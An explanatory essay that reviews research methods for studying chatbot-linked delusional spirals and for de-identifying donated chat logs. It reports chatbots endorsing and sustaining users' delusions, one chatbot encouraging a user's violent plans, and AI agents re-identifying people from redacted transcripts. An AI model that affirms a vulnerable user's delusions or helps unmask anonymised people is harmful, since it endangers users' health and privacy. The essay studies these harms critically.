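Looking only at people who came to harm is a reasonable way to start studying a problem that is rare or poorly understood. A few logs can prove, for instance, that a widely used chatbot has encouraged a user's violent plans. Researchers can also use the logs to get ideas about what to look for in larger samples and to make tests more realistic.

The 19 users' logs can't be used to estimate how often chatbots harm people, because they come only from users who reported harm. They also can't be used to identify risk factors, a limit that is easier to overlook. Suppose all 19 users saw the chatbot claim to have feelings. Such claims may be a warning sign if only half of unharmed users with equally long chats saw them, but they wouldn't distinguish the two groups if nearly all unharmed users saw them too. The 19 logs would look the same in both cases.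 To tell which is true, researchers would need a comparison group of people who used the same models just as heavily and reported no harm.

The logs contain hints of earlier vulnerability. Fifteen of the 19 users sent at least five messages that the annotator flagged as reporting a mental health diagnosis, including self-diagnoses, and 16 sent at least five flagged as expressing isolation. Illness and loneliness may have led people to the chatbot, made them more prone to delusion, or both. The researchers had no medical records to establish the order of events.

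Public accounts of the study have been less careful. *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), a news article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, refers to 19 conversations instead of 4,761. It also reports that the spirals "led to ruined relationships and careers", but the evidence supports only the weaker claim that people suffered these losses during or after the conversations.

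### Romantic messages and longer conversations

Moore and colleagues compared messages at the same relative position in their conversations. The rest of the conversation was, on average, more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after one that did not. They conclude that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations", but their analysis cannot show that these themes made conversations longer.

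A message that comes a fraction f of the way through a conversation of L messages has (1 − f)L messages after it. Halfway through, 500 messages remain in a conversation of 1,000, and 50 remain in one of 100. Comparing messages at the same f is therefore largely a comparison of total conversation length. The result shows roughly that romantic messages tend to appear in conversations more than twice as long, but it does not show whether the romantic messages or the length came first.

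The chatbot's affection may have kept people talking. But a long conversation also gives romance more time to develop, and a lonely or manic user might both write more and declare love sooner. The researchers' margins of error account for similarities among messages from the same user, but this does not remove the differences between users. Comparing each user's romantic conversations with their other conversations would remove some of those differences.

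### Who drives the delusion

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, examined how users and chatbots influence each other over time, using 390,447 messages from 19 people. They reduced each message to a yes or no, depending on whether it endorsed a delusion. In their model, every delusional message pushes later messages towards delusion, and the push fades with each turn. After t turns its strength is proportional to βe^(−λt), where β is the size of the push and λ is how fast it fades. Pushes add up, so frequent delusional messages can keep the pressure high. The model estimates four routes separately:

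| Route of influence | Size of push (β) | Half-life in turns | Typical effect on the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User to the user's own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

A user's delusional message affects the chatbot strongly but briefly, while the chatbot's effect on the user starts weaker and lasts longer. Over a whole conversation, the largest effect is that of the chatbot's earlier replies on its later ones, because once it has endorsed a delusion, it tends to keep doing so. Mehta and colleagues conclude that safety tests should also measure whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply.

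The model fitted the logs much better with the route from chatbot to user than without it. The chatbot's earlier messages therefore help predict the user's later ones, beyond what the user's own earlier messages predict. Statisticians call this Granger causality, but it does not prove cause. The researchers acknowledge that something unrecorded could affect both the user's messages and the chatbot's. A worsening illness, for example, might do so.

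Errors in the labels could produce the same pattern. The annotator found 80% of the users' delusional messages, and about a third of its flags were wrong, but the model treats every label as correct. Suppose that Mara, the invented bookkeeper, hints at her belief in a message that the annotator misses. The chatbot spells the belief out in its reply, and she then states it openly. This would count in the model as the chatbot influencing her, although she already held the belief.

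*DelusionEval* provides firmer evidence about the chatbot's behavior, because its researchers controlled what the chatbot received. When they gave GPT-5.4 an extra 100 earlier messages, delusional content rose by about 4 percentage points and discouragement of harm fell by about 4. Both changes remained after the researchers accounted for similar content in the chatbot's earlier replies, so a long history can itself change how a chatbot responds. But no user was present, so the test cannot show whether the changed replies would have made anyone's condition worse.

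Models differed widely on the same test. GPT-5.4 produced delusional content in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 50.3% for the older GPT-4o and 70% for Grok 4.20. The test replays harmful stretches of conversation, so these figures don't measure how often the models produce delusional content in ordinary use.

Interviews fill in some of what the logs omit. In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such an episode. Many had started with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support, role-play or ambitious joint projects. Some sought patents or publicised their work, and some lost sleep, lost money or strained their relationships.

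Moore and colleagues, whose study shares many participants with the interview study, report that the interview accounts corroborate the chat logs. This is useful, but the two sources are not independent, since many of the same people provided both. People looking back may also describe the episode in terms they learned from a support group or the news, and may not know whether the sleeplessness began before or after the delusion.

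### Donors who may still be unwell

Someone who reports that a chatbot harmed them has usually gained some distance from the episode. Their consent is therefore more meaningful than a crisis line texter's, but they may not have fully recovered. Moore and colleagues end their paper with a message in which a participant forgives the chatbot for lying and promises not to turn away. A donor might feel the same way, or might hope that the researchers will confirm a discovery. Before accepting a log, researchers could ask donors to explain the study's purpose in their own words and give them a few weeks to change their minds.

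The user who died could not have consented to the study. Family members shared some of the logs, presumably including this user's. The Common Rule covers only living people, so a relative's permission may be more than it requires. But a relative cannot know whether the user would have wanted strangers to read their declarations of love to a chatbot.

Researchers may also find signs in a log that its donor is in danger now. The paper's ethics statement covers IRB approval, de-identification and the researchers' training, but not what they would do in that case. Survey respondents could skip any question, and the Human Line Project's logs arrived without identifiers, so the team might have read a suicide plan without knowing whose it was.

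Researchers should at least be honest with such a donor about when someone will read the logs. People may assume that someone will read their upload straight away, so the form should warn them that nobody is monitoring it and tell them where to find help. If a team collects recent logs, a clinician should read the last few days of messages soon after the logs arrive. Donors should also be able to agree in advance to how they can be contacted. If a support group passes on the logs, it could keep a private list of who sent which log and contact donors itself. The list would create a privacy risk, but the risk is worth taking when the logs are recent.

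The annotator could help decide which logs a clinician opens first, but it could not replace the clinician, because nobody knows what share of suicidal messages it catches.

Threats against others need a separate rule. The user who died had believed that OpenAI was committing genocide and wrote of killing its employees. That danger had passed by the time the researchers read the log, but with a living donor they would have to decide whether to warn anyone. Many US states require or allow therapists to act on a credible threat against an identifiable person, but the legal position of a computer scientist reading an old log is less certain. The consent form should explain when the team would break confidentiality, so that donors can judge the risk of taking part.

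### Strain on the people who read the logs

The team, which included graduate students, reviewed all the transcripts by hand. The paper warns readers about self-harm, trauma and violence, but its ethics statement mentions no support for the researchers.

An annotator reduces how much people have to read, but it also concentrates the worst material. Of the 214 messages flagged as suicidal or violent, 151 actually were. A random sample of the same size would probably have contained none. The two people who checked the flagged messages also had to discuss every disagreement, and so reread some of the messages.

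A team can divide this work, limit the hours, let people decline certain material and give them someone to talk to. These measures probably improve the data too, because an exhausted reader may miss threats or see them where there are none.

### Withheld logs and company funding

The team released its codebook, software and labels but withheld the full logs. Mehta and colleagues likewise plan to release labels without text or timestamps. Other researchers can rerun the statistics with this material, but they cannot check whether a message labelled as delusional was really a joke or a line of fiction. Withholding the logs is still the right choice given what they contain. Letting approved outsiders read a sample on a secure machine would solve much of this problem.

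The paper still includes verbatim quotations and a summary of each user's story. Some participants have appeared in prominent news coverage, so readers who followed it could probably recognise them. Being recognised may not trouble people who have already gone public, but relatives or colleagues might also recognise someone who has not.

*DelusionEval* went further in releasing text. In one passage, the team says it does not release the evaluation data, but according to the ethics statement, reviewed excerpts are available under a data use agreement, and the paper links to them. Software replaced names and other identifiers in these excerpts, and eight researchers then removed those it had missed, though even well-redacted text can reveal a good deal about its author. The team considered the longer histories impossible to clean reliably and kept them private, but ran them through GPT-5.4.

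Gemini had already processed every message in the first study, so the logs passed through models made by both Google and OpenAI. A donor who blames OpenAI for a breakdown might object to its models processing their logs, and a consent form should mention which companies' models will be used.

Such a donor might also want to know that OpenAI supported the first study with a gift and credits for using its models, and funded *DelusionEval* through a grant programme on mental health and AI. Google also gave credits, and other funders included the US National Science Foundation and, by its own account, Stanford HAI. The first study's findings were unfavourable to OpenAI, whose models produced most of the harmful replies.

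The results of *DelusionEval* call for more caution, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models were among the best performers and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, scored the replies. A model may favour replies that resemble its own. In earlier checks, GPT-5.1 also agreed with human labels less than Gemini did, with a kappa of 0.509 compared with 0.562. Nothing suggests that the funding influenced the results. Rescoring the replies with Gemini would show whether the choice of judge influenced them.

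## Chat histories donated by ordinary users

The Stanford study of 19 users lacked a comparison group of unharmed users. Researchers can build one by asking ordinary users to donate their logs, whatever their experience. They can also survey donors about their mental health, so they don't have to rely on the chats alone. But most users refuse or drop out, and those who donate differ from those who don't.

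### From export to upload

Researchers often recruit donors through a platform such as Prolific, where people earn small sums for taking part in studies. After giving consent, the donor asks the chatbot company for a copy of their data, downloads the file and uploads it to the researchers' website. A browser extension can also copy chats from the donor's account. The donor fills in a survey before or after the upload, and the researchers pay for both the survey and the upload.

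In Europe, Article 15 of the GDPR supports the export by giving people the right to a copy of their data, and a related right lets them take data to another service. The company owes the copy to the user, so it cannot block a study by refusing to work with the researchers, but it doesn't have to make the file convenient for research. Zhao, Magu and colleagues (2026), in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data*, warn that exports differ between services and change over time, so software written for this year's files may fail on next year's.

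Karnam and colleagues asked 300 ChatGPT users to exercise this right. The GDPR normally doesn't protect the 149 who lived in the United States, but they could take part because OpenAI lets them export their data too. OpenAI could withdraw that option more easily in the United States than in Europe.

Some tools remove data from a donor's chat export before it leaves their device. Port, an open-source program, extracts only what the study needs. Dona, a tool for messaging apps, sends researchers the time and length of each message but not the text. Data like this would show that Mara, the invented bookkeeper, was sending 200 messages a night, but not that she saw hidden messages in her invoices. Researchers who study delusions need the text, so they can remove names and places but must keep most of the conversation.

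Many people who say they would donate their data never do. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of more than 900 German Facebook users in which about 80% said they would donate data, but only a third of those people, or roughly 27% of everyone asked, completed the donation.

### Who donated Character.AI chats

For *The Rise of AI Companions*, researchers recruited Character.AI users through Prolific. Of the 2,836 people who enrolled, 1,417 were eligible and 1,131 completed a ten-minute survey for $4. They could earn another $20 by donating chats, and about one in five did. A Chrome extension saved the chats to the donor's computer, where the donor could review and redact them before uploading the file. Donors also chose which conversations to share.

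An earlier version of the paper has 244 donors and 413,509 messages, while the current one has 237 donors and 464,687 messages. Stanford HAI's news article *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) still gives 244 donors and wrongly describes their transcripts as complete.

Because everyone had answered the survey, the researchers could compare donors with non-donors. These figures come from the version with 244 donors:

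| | Donors | Non-donors |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 28.0 | 31.4 |
| Single | 52.7% | 37.0% |
| Mainly used chatbots for entertainment | 65.8% | 30.3% |
| Mainly used chatbots for productivity | 13.5% | 47.7% |
| Mainly used chatbots for companionship | 12.7% | 11.6% |
| Intensity of use (average standardised score) | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| Well-being (average score) | 4.36 | 4.90 |

Donors had lower well-being than non-donors, but the difference was no longer statistically clear (p = 0.071) after the researchers accounted for the other characteristics. People more willing to confide in chatbots were also more likely to donate, with each extra point on a seven-point self-disclosure scale raising the odds by about 30%. The donated chats therefore probably contain more personal material than usual.

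According to the researchers' figures, donors used chatbots less intensively than non-donors. Their average intensity score was lower, and in the regression each extra point cut the odds of donating by almost half. The donated chats therefore under-represent heavy users, who matter most in a study of attachment to chatbots. However, the researchers write that donors used chatbots more intensively. They did not simply swap the two groups, because their description matches the figures for age and relationship status. In the current version, they have corrected the table caption but not the text.

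Almost half of the non-donors said they used Character.AI mainly for productivity, which is also odd because the service is built around fictional characters and companions. Some may have exaggerated their use to qualify for the survey fee, in which case they had few chats to donate. Careless respondents who agreed with most statements would tend to score high on both intensity and well-being, which could help explain why intensity went with higher well-being in the survey but not in the analysis of donated chats.

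### Companionship and well-being

The researchers measured companionship use by the person's stated main purpose, by their description of the relationship, and by the share of their donated sessions that a language model classified as companionship. On all three measures, more companionship use went with lower well-being, with coefficients of −0.48, −0.32 and −0.27. The estimates adjust for intensity of use, age, gender, relationship status and time on the service. Only the third measure uses donated chats, so selection into donation cannot explain the results for the first two. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot establish cause, and unhappy people may seek companionship from chatbots.

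Companionship was also much more common by some measures than by others. Under 12% of people named it as their main purpose, but about half described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner". According to Stanford HAI, more than 80% of the donated sessions involved seeking emotional or social support. Donors were barely more likely than non-donors to name companionship as their main purpose, so a difference in purpose doesn't explain the 80%. They may have shared their more personal chats, or the model may have applied the label too broadly.

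The researchers report that 18.0% of conversations with high self-disclosure involved suicidal thoughts. These conversations are a subset of the chats that donors chose to share, so the figure is not the proportion of Character.AI users who are suicidal.

According to the paper's earlier abstract, the link between companionship and low well-being was stronger in people without much human support. In the current version, the researchers find no meaningful difference by social network size. According to the news article, intense use went with poor well-being among people with small networks. In the current regression, however, more intense use went with higher well-being, and the coefficient was 0.25 for people with an average-sized network and 0.36 for those with a network one standard deviation smaller.

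### How donation distorts a rate

Suppose 100,000 people use a chatbot and it harms 2% of them, or 2,000 people. If 10% of the harmed users donate their logs and 1% of the others do, researchers receive logs from 200 harmed users and 980 others. About 17% of the donors were harmed, more than eight times the true rate. Recruiting ten times as many donors the same way would still give about 17%, but with a smaller margin of error, so the wrong estimate would look more reliable.

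Harmed users may instead be less likely to donate, because they are too ill to export their chats, are ashamed of what they wrote, or have died. If only 0.1% of them donate, researchers receive 2 logs from harmed users and 980 from the others. The apparent rate of harm is then 0.2%, a tenth of the true rate.

In general, the odds of harm among donors equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of harmed users' donation rate to unharmed users'. That ratio is 10 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. In real studies, researchers don't know the ratio, because they would need to find out which non-donors were harmed.

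Both distortions can happen at once. Suppose 1,800 of the harmed users had mild problems and 10% of them donated, while the other 200 had severe problems and none donated. About 16% of donors would then have been harmed, so the logs would exaggerate how common harm is but contain none of the severe cases.

Researchers can sometimes partly measure how people who donate data differ from those who don't. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), researchers asked 767 people who had already donated ChatGPT histories for their Prolific records as well. The 425 who agreed had a median of 0.252 ChatGPT conversations a day, compared with 0.259 for the other 342. Willingness to donate again therefore had little to do with how much people used ChatGPT, but the comparison leaves out everyone who refused to donate their ChatGPT history.

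### The Heckman correction

To adjust for who donated, the Character.AI researchers used a method named after the economist James Heckman. It first uses everyone in the survey to estimate each person's chance of donating. It then adds a term for selection to the model of donors' well-being:

Expected well-being of a donor = b·x + c·λ(z)

Here x stands for the person's recorded characteristics, including companionship use, and b for the weight of each. The score z comes from the first step and is higher for people who were more likely to donate. λ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z divided by the area under the curve to the left of z. It is about 0.8 for someone with a 50% chance of donating and about 1.75 for someone with a 10% chance. A person who donates despite a low estimated chance probably has some unrecorded reason, and c measures how strongly such reasons are related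 to well-being. If c is zero, these reasons don't bias the result.

The method assumes that the unrecorded influences on donating and on well-being jointly follow a normal distribution. In practice, it also needs a variable that affects whether people donate but has no direct effect on their well-being. Without one, λ(z) is almost a straight-line function of characteristics already in the model, such as age, and the method can hardly separate selection from the ordinary effects of those characteristics.

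The Character.AI study has no such variable. Its selection equation uses time on the service, gender, age and relationship status, all of which are also in the well-being model. The equation omits entertainment use, self-disclosure and intensity, although these were among the strongest predictors of donating.

In the survey model based on people's main purpose, the 95% confidence interval for baseline well-being runs from 4.31 to 4.83. In the corrected model for donors, it runs from 0.61 to 6.71, almost 12 times as wide. The smaller sample alone would only about double the width. The estimate for companionship is more precise, with an interval from −0.46 to −0.09, but its agreement with the survey results is better evidence than the correction is.

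A future study could randomly offer people either $10 or $30 for their chats. If the larger sum persuaded more people to donate, the amount offered could serve as the missing variable because it was assigned by chance. The correction would still not account for which chats donors withheld, or for people who never took the survey.

### What the filters remove

Researchers also exclude some people before they can decide whether to donate. The Character.AI study required more than a month of use and conversations with at least three different chatbots. These rules exclude new users and anyone devoted to a single character, who may be among the most attached. All participants were adults, so the study has no data on teenagers.

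Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. The first requirement excludes light users. The second excludes new users and anyone who had a crisis in the first month and then stopped using the chatbot. Only 837 of WildChat's 2.6 million users met both requirements, but about 95% of WildChat's users had just one conversation, so the requirements probably exclude a smaller share of people with ChatGPT accounts.

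These rules suit a study of change over time. The donors had been active for 714 days on average, and the researchers found that conversations about mental health grew by 19% between an early GPT-3.5 model and GPT-4o. But the trend leaves out people who gave up on ChatGPT early because it upset them or didn't help.

In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, most of the data loss happened after users donated their transcripts. The researchers started with 553 transcripts from users of Character.AI and Replika, a companion app, and kept 145 after removing role-play unconnected to the user's real identity and transcripts too short for meaningful interaction. They kept 47 of the 57 Replika transcripts but only 98 of the 496 from Character.AI.

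Removing role-play prevents a fictional character's despair from being counted as the user's own. But it can also exclude people who express real distress through a character, especially if they find that easier than writing about themselves. Fiction and sincere belief can also be hard to separate. In the study of 19 users who reported harm, one fell in love with a character they had asked the chatbot to play. The length rule removes conversations too short to develop, but it may also exclude someone who mentioned suicide, received a poor reply and left.

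### Letting donors choose their chats

Zhao and colleagues recommend letting donors choose which services, types of data and dates to share. This respects donors' privacy, but it also lets them leave out what researchers most need to see. Mara might share everything except three weeks in March. A person who is still deluded might share only the chats that seem to prove the discovery.

Such choices can also distort comparisons between chatbots. *When Chatbots Accommodate* reports that GPT-4.1 was about 30 percentage points more likely than Replika to respond with practical support when users described inner distress. But the GPT-4.1 transcripts came from a controlled study in which 110 people talked to the chatbot weekly for four weeks, while Replika users chose which transcripts to donate. If they favoured affectionate conversations, the data would understate how often Replika offers practical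 support. The researchers therefore treat the results as differences between datasets and settings, not just between chatbots.

Karnam and colleagues instead required the whole conversation file. This prevents donors from picking their favourite chats, but someone who is ashamed of one conversation must delete it before exporting the file or refuse to take part. Researchers could compromise by letting people withhold chats but asking permission to record the date, time and length of each one. They could then see whether the withheld chats took place late at night or during an unusually busy month, without reading them.

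### Payment

Payments for similar material vary widely. The Character.AI donors received $20 for an average of about 20 sessions, about a dollar each. Karnam and colleagues paid $5 for an average of 461 conversations, about a cent each. They offered $2 more for the survey, $3 for other files, and $1 each for shared chats and ratings of replies.

If researchers didn't pay donors, they would attract more people with a grievance or a cause. But payment can pressure poorer people into sharing chats they would rather keep private, and it gives others a reason to exaggerate how much they use chatbots. Paying separately for each kind of data adds to the pressure. It would be fairer to pay donors for the time a donation takes, and to pay them the same amount even if they withhold some chats.

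*From Retrieval to Synthesis* paid students $10 for their ChatGPT histories, plus $2 for each of up to five friends they referred. Referrals are a cheap way to recruit, but friends may use chatbots in similar ways, which would make the sample less varied. A referral also reveals to the friend that the student took part, which would be a greater intrusion in a study of mental illness.

### Withdrawal after the link is gone

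The researchers could not delete a history after donation, even if the student wanted to withdraw, because they had cut the link between these students and their files. They had collected email addresses only to send payments, stored them separately, and replaced each with a one-way hash, a code that is hard to turn back into an address. If someone stole the data, no list would connect the students to their chats. The researchers also plan to release the de-identified histories, and they will not be able to recall copies that others have downloaded.

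The researchers could have kept the files anonymous and still allowed deletion by giving each donor a random code at upload and storing the same code with the file, without recording who received it. A student who later regretted donating a file could then have used the code to request its deletion.

*MonitrLLM* (2026) uses a similar method. Its browser extension lets people submit ChatGPT conversations for evaluation. The extension stores a random ID in their browser, which they can use to view or delete their submissions at any time. Donors who change computers may lose the ID, so they should also be able to save it elsewhere.

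Being able to delete donated chats matters especially to someone who donates while manic or deluded and sees the chats differently after recovering. Researchers can delete the chats completely only while they control every copy, so the consent form should give the date when they will first share the data.

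## What de-identified ChatGPT histories still reveal

Researchers who collect chat logs usually promise to de-identify them by removing names, places and other details that point to a person. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* plans to release its students' ChatGPT histories in de-identified form, and a US court relied on de-identification when it ordered OpenAI to hand over a large sample of chats. But a long history contains many clues that nobody thinks to remove. A language model may be able to deduce the user's age, sex or illness from them, which is called attribute inference. Re-identification means going further and working out who the user is.

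### Guessing country, gender and age

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested whether personal attributes could be inferred from ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They recruited the donors through Clickworker, a site that pays people for small online tasks, and knew each donor's country, gender and age.

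The researchers first used Llama 3.3, a language model that anyone can download, to remove messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, such as "I am a single mom of two." They then used the same model to predict each user's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages. It made each prediction 20 times, starting with the first 5% of the history and adding another 5% each time.

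The researchers scored the guesses with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. When the model predicted that a user was a woman, it was right 76% of the time (precision), but it identified only 50% of the women (recall), which gives an F1 of about 0.6. The overall scores are averages of each group's F1, weighted by group size.

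| | Country | Gender | Age bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, weighted F1 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Simpler model based on word use, style and topics, weighted F1 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Users the language model guessed correctly | 81% | 76% | 52% |
| Users guessed correctly by always naming the largest group | 43% | 66% | 40% |

The country result is strong, but the gender result is more modest because two-thirds of the donors were men. For age, the language model barely beat the simpler model, although the paper's abstract describes all three results as well above the baselines.

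Country may also have been easier to guess than the score suggests. Many Brazilians wrote in Portuguese, and the filter's instructions did not mention place of residence. According to the paper's introduction, software also removed place names, but the methods section describes that software only as part of a separate audit. Some chats may therefore have kept place names that revealed the user's country, as in a request for a plumber in Karachi.

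From the first 5% of a history, about 20 messages for a typical user, the model guessed country correctly for 59% of users and gender for 73%. But for half of the users whose age bracket it eventually got right, it needed at least 70% of their history to settle on that answer.

The model mistook 165 of the 360 women for men, but only 56 of the 697 men for women, and it placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. It correctly identified 75% of Nigerians and 53% of Pakistanis. Contrary to the introduction, it cannot have taken all the others for Americans or Britons, because it misread about 140 people from those two countries and gave only 113 American or British answers across all four countries.

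In 600 of the model's explanations, the researchers found that it associated technical topics with men and Westerners, fluent English with Americans, and current interests with young people. A model's explanation may not reflect how it produced its answer, but these associations are consistent with the model's errors.

Such errors would matter in crisis research because some logs, like the Human Line Project's, lack the user's age or gender. If researchers filled the gaps with a model's guesses, they could report too few women and nobody over 45. Zaman and Garimella did not test whether the model could infer a mental illness.

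### From a guess to a name

An attacker who correctly guesses that someone is a Nigerian man aged 25 to 34 has only narrowed the search to millions of people. To name the man, the attacker must combine more specific clues with outside information. An AI agent, which is a language model that can search the web and act on what it finds, makes this much easier.

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave such an agent 30 ChatGPT conversations after masking names, email addresses and file paths. The agent correctly named one person by combining a rough location, an employer, a research topic, publications and dated events. The researchers could confirm the name because the logs came from a group of at most 12 people they knew. They had picked the 30 conversations for their private content, and they say such cases cannot show how often re-identification would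 succeed.

More evidence comes from 1,250 redacted interviews about AI use at work that Anthropic published. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific publications, and in some cases to one person. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) ran the attack on all 1,250 and found evidence pointing to a specific person or small group in 53, or about 4%. None of the interviewees confirmed the matches.

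Scientists are unusually easy to trace because they publish their work under their own names. Mara, the invented bookkeeper who finds messages in her clients' invoices, would leave fewer professional traces, but she might post about her discovery or appear in a news story. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent can also re-identify people from pseudonymous online profiles, matching what a human investigator would need hours to do.

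### Health details in chats and memories

Re-identification does more harm when the log contains health information. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) used Llama 3.3 to examine 179,057 conversations from the same 1,057 donors. The model found personal health information in 21.31% of them and rated 3.62% as a high or extreme privacy risk.

These figures depend heavily on the definitions. The researchers counted diet, exercise, and an age given for context in a medical question. They also told the model to assume that any symptom was the user's own unless the user said otherwise. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) sorted conversations from the wider group of 1,252 donors by topic and classed only 15,555 of 202,590 (7.7%) as about health.

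The risk rating also reflects how sensitive a conversation is more than how easily someone could identify the user. A conversation about a stigmatised condition, such as a mental illness or HIV, received the highest rating even if it gave no clue to the user's identity.

Zaman and Hoque also examined 7,051 entries that ChatGPT had saved to its memory, a store of facts about the user that it draws on in later chats. In 95.36% of cases, the user's preceding message contained no phrase such as "remember this", so ChatGPT had apparently saved the fact unprompted. The researchers rated 3.63% of memory entries as high or extreme risk, almost the same share as for conversations, so their ratings do not support their argument that memory disproportionately keeps high-risk details.

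Memory entries still need careful redaction, because one sentence can combine an age, a job, a town and a diagnosis that the user mentioned months apart. A team that redacts the chats but overlooks these entries could release a profile of the user.

### Removing details from a crisis message

Suppose that Mara writes this to the chatbot:

> It's Mara, 07700 900123. Dr Okafor put my dose up and I've stopped taking it. Jen talked me off Tarn Bridge last night, it's on the news. The invoices say I have to go back at 4:44.

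The simplest protection is pattern matching, where software searches for text in a known format, such as a phone number or email address. It would remove Mara's number but leave the names. Hospitals can improve on this by searching each record for the patient's name. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (Ford, Pillinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that a London mental health trust achieved 98% precision and recall this way.

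Researchers who do not collect donors' names cannot search the chat logs for them. A program on the donor's own device could run that search before upload, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used one to remove names and email addresses. But searching for the donor's name does not remove the names of other people mentioned in the chats, such as "Jen" or "Dr Okafor".

Named-entity removal also hides other people's names. A trained program replaces the names of people, places and organisations with labels. Part of Mara's message becomes "PERSON talked me off LOCATION last night, it's on the news." A reader can no longer tell whether the doctor or somebody else helped her, which matters in a study of whether people in crisis have support. Anyone who searches that day's news for a rescue from a bridge may still find her.

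*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested Presidio, Microsoft's widely used tool for removing personal information, on texts from invented people. After removal, 41% of these people were still identifiable when their texts gave details in standard form, and 77% when the details were in unusual forms, such as slang or partly masked numbers. The team counted people as identifiable if a model could recover a direct identifier, such as a name, or enough other facts to narrow the possible matches to fewer than five Americans. The team chose profiles with rare combinations of traits, so the rates would probably be lower for ordinary users.

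Some teams replace real details with invented ones, so that if the software misses a name, readers cannot tell it is real. Zaman and Hoque used this method for the examples in their paper. In Mara's message, Jen might become Anna, and 4:44 might become 6:15. But Mara's delusion is about repeating numbers, so 6:15 would hide the link between her delusion and her plan to return to the bridge. Changing 4:44 to 5:55 would preserve the link, but only someone who understood the delusion would know to do that.

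A paraphrase hides more. Mara's message might become "The user has stopped her medication, survived a recent crisis and believes that she must repeat it." This removes the searchable wording, the bridge and the time, but also the urgency and the fact that Mara attributes the instruction to her invoices. Studies of wording could not use such text. For example, ten Thij and colleagues counted set phrases, such as the Dutch for "I will never", in suicide helpline chats.

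Paraphrasing can leave a person's story recognisable. In *Anonpsy* (2026), psychiatrists compared rewritten case histories with the originals, and in one case the versions from both rewriting methods still reminded them of the original patient. Some companies, including Anthropic, go further and publish only summaries that each cover many conversations.

Li and colleagues measured the trade-off by cleaning the 53 identifiable interviews in different ways. They then tested whether three AI models could identify the speakers again and how much of the research content another model could still recover.

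| Method | Interviews re-identified, out of 53 | Research content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Named-entity removal with Presidio | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite with brief instructions | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| One rewrite with detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 96.5% |
| Repeated rewriting aimed at each interview's own clues | 0 to 7 | 72.0% to 76.1% |
| Random word changes at the strongest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

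The researchers chose these interviews because an agent had already identified them, so the table does not give the risk for a typical log. It does show that removing names often fails to prevent re-identification when the other details are distinctive. *AgentDoxx* (2026) similarly reports that at least one model could still re-identify 85.3% of a sample of transcripts that had been identifiable before their names were masked.

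A secure research environment protects the text by letting researchers analyse it but not copy it, either on a remote system like Crisis Text Line's or in a supervised room. Staff check results before release. Mara's message could stay almost intact, and researchers might export only the number of users who stopped their medication and described a plan to harm themselves in the same week.

Analyzing the chat histories inside a secure environment keeps the detail that other methods destroy. But the environment has to block web access, since an AI agent needs both the text and a search engine to identify someone. Without web access, researchers have to run their annotation model locally instead of sending messages to a company's model. Zaman and Hoque chose an open model so that they could work offline.

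### The US list and the European test

US and European law define de-identified data differently. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, includes a rule called Safe Harbor, which lists 18 kinds of identifier to remove, including names, phone numbers, most places smaller than a state, and dates more exact than a year. The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify the person from what remains. HIPAA covers healthcare providers, insurers and some of their contractors, so it usually does not apply to a chatbot company or a university that receives donated chats. Many researchers still use the list as a guide.

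Europe's GDPR treats data as anonymous only if nobody could identify the person, directly or indirectly, by any means reasonably likely to be used, and it has no list of identifiers whose removal would be enough. Text without names usually fails this test if it contains other clues to the person's identity. Krčo and colleagues note that UK health guidance requires every combination of recorded details to match at least five people.

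A hospital could remove everything on the Safe Harbor list from Mara's message and still leave in the references to the rescue and the news coverage. The rule on actual knowledge should stop staff from sharing the text if they knew about the story, but otherwise the message could meet the standard. Under the European test, they would have to consider what a stranger could find with a search engine.

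The list is easier to apply, and two organisations using it should get similar results. The European test fits the danger better, but its result can change over time. A log that seemed anonymous in 2023 may not be now, because AI agents can do searches that few people would have had the patience for.

### Recognisable events, words and relatives

Crisis logs are harder to protect than most chats because crises often leave public traces. A rescue, an arrest or a death may appear in the local news with a name, a place and a date. Ford and colleagues give the example of a patient's release from prison on a particular date. Once someone links the event to the log, they can read everything else in it, including months of messages about sex, debt or family quarrels.

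Researchers can make the link harder by removing exact dates. For example, ten Thij and colleagues gave each time as the time elapsed since the start of the chat. This preserves the order of events within a conversation, but a study using such data couldn't show that a user wrote mostly at 3 a.m., which may matter in mania. Shifting all of one user's dates by the same number of weeks would preserve the gaps between messages and the time of day.

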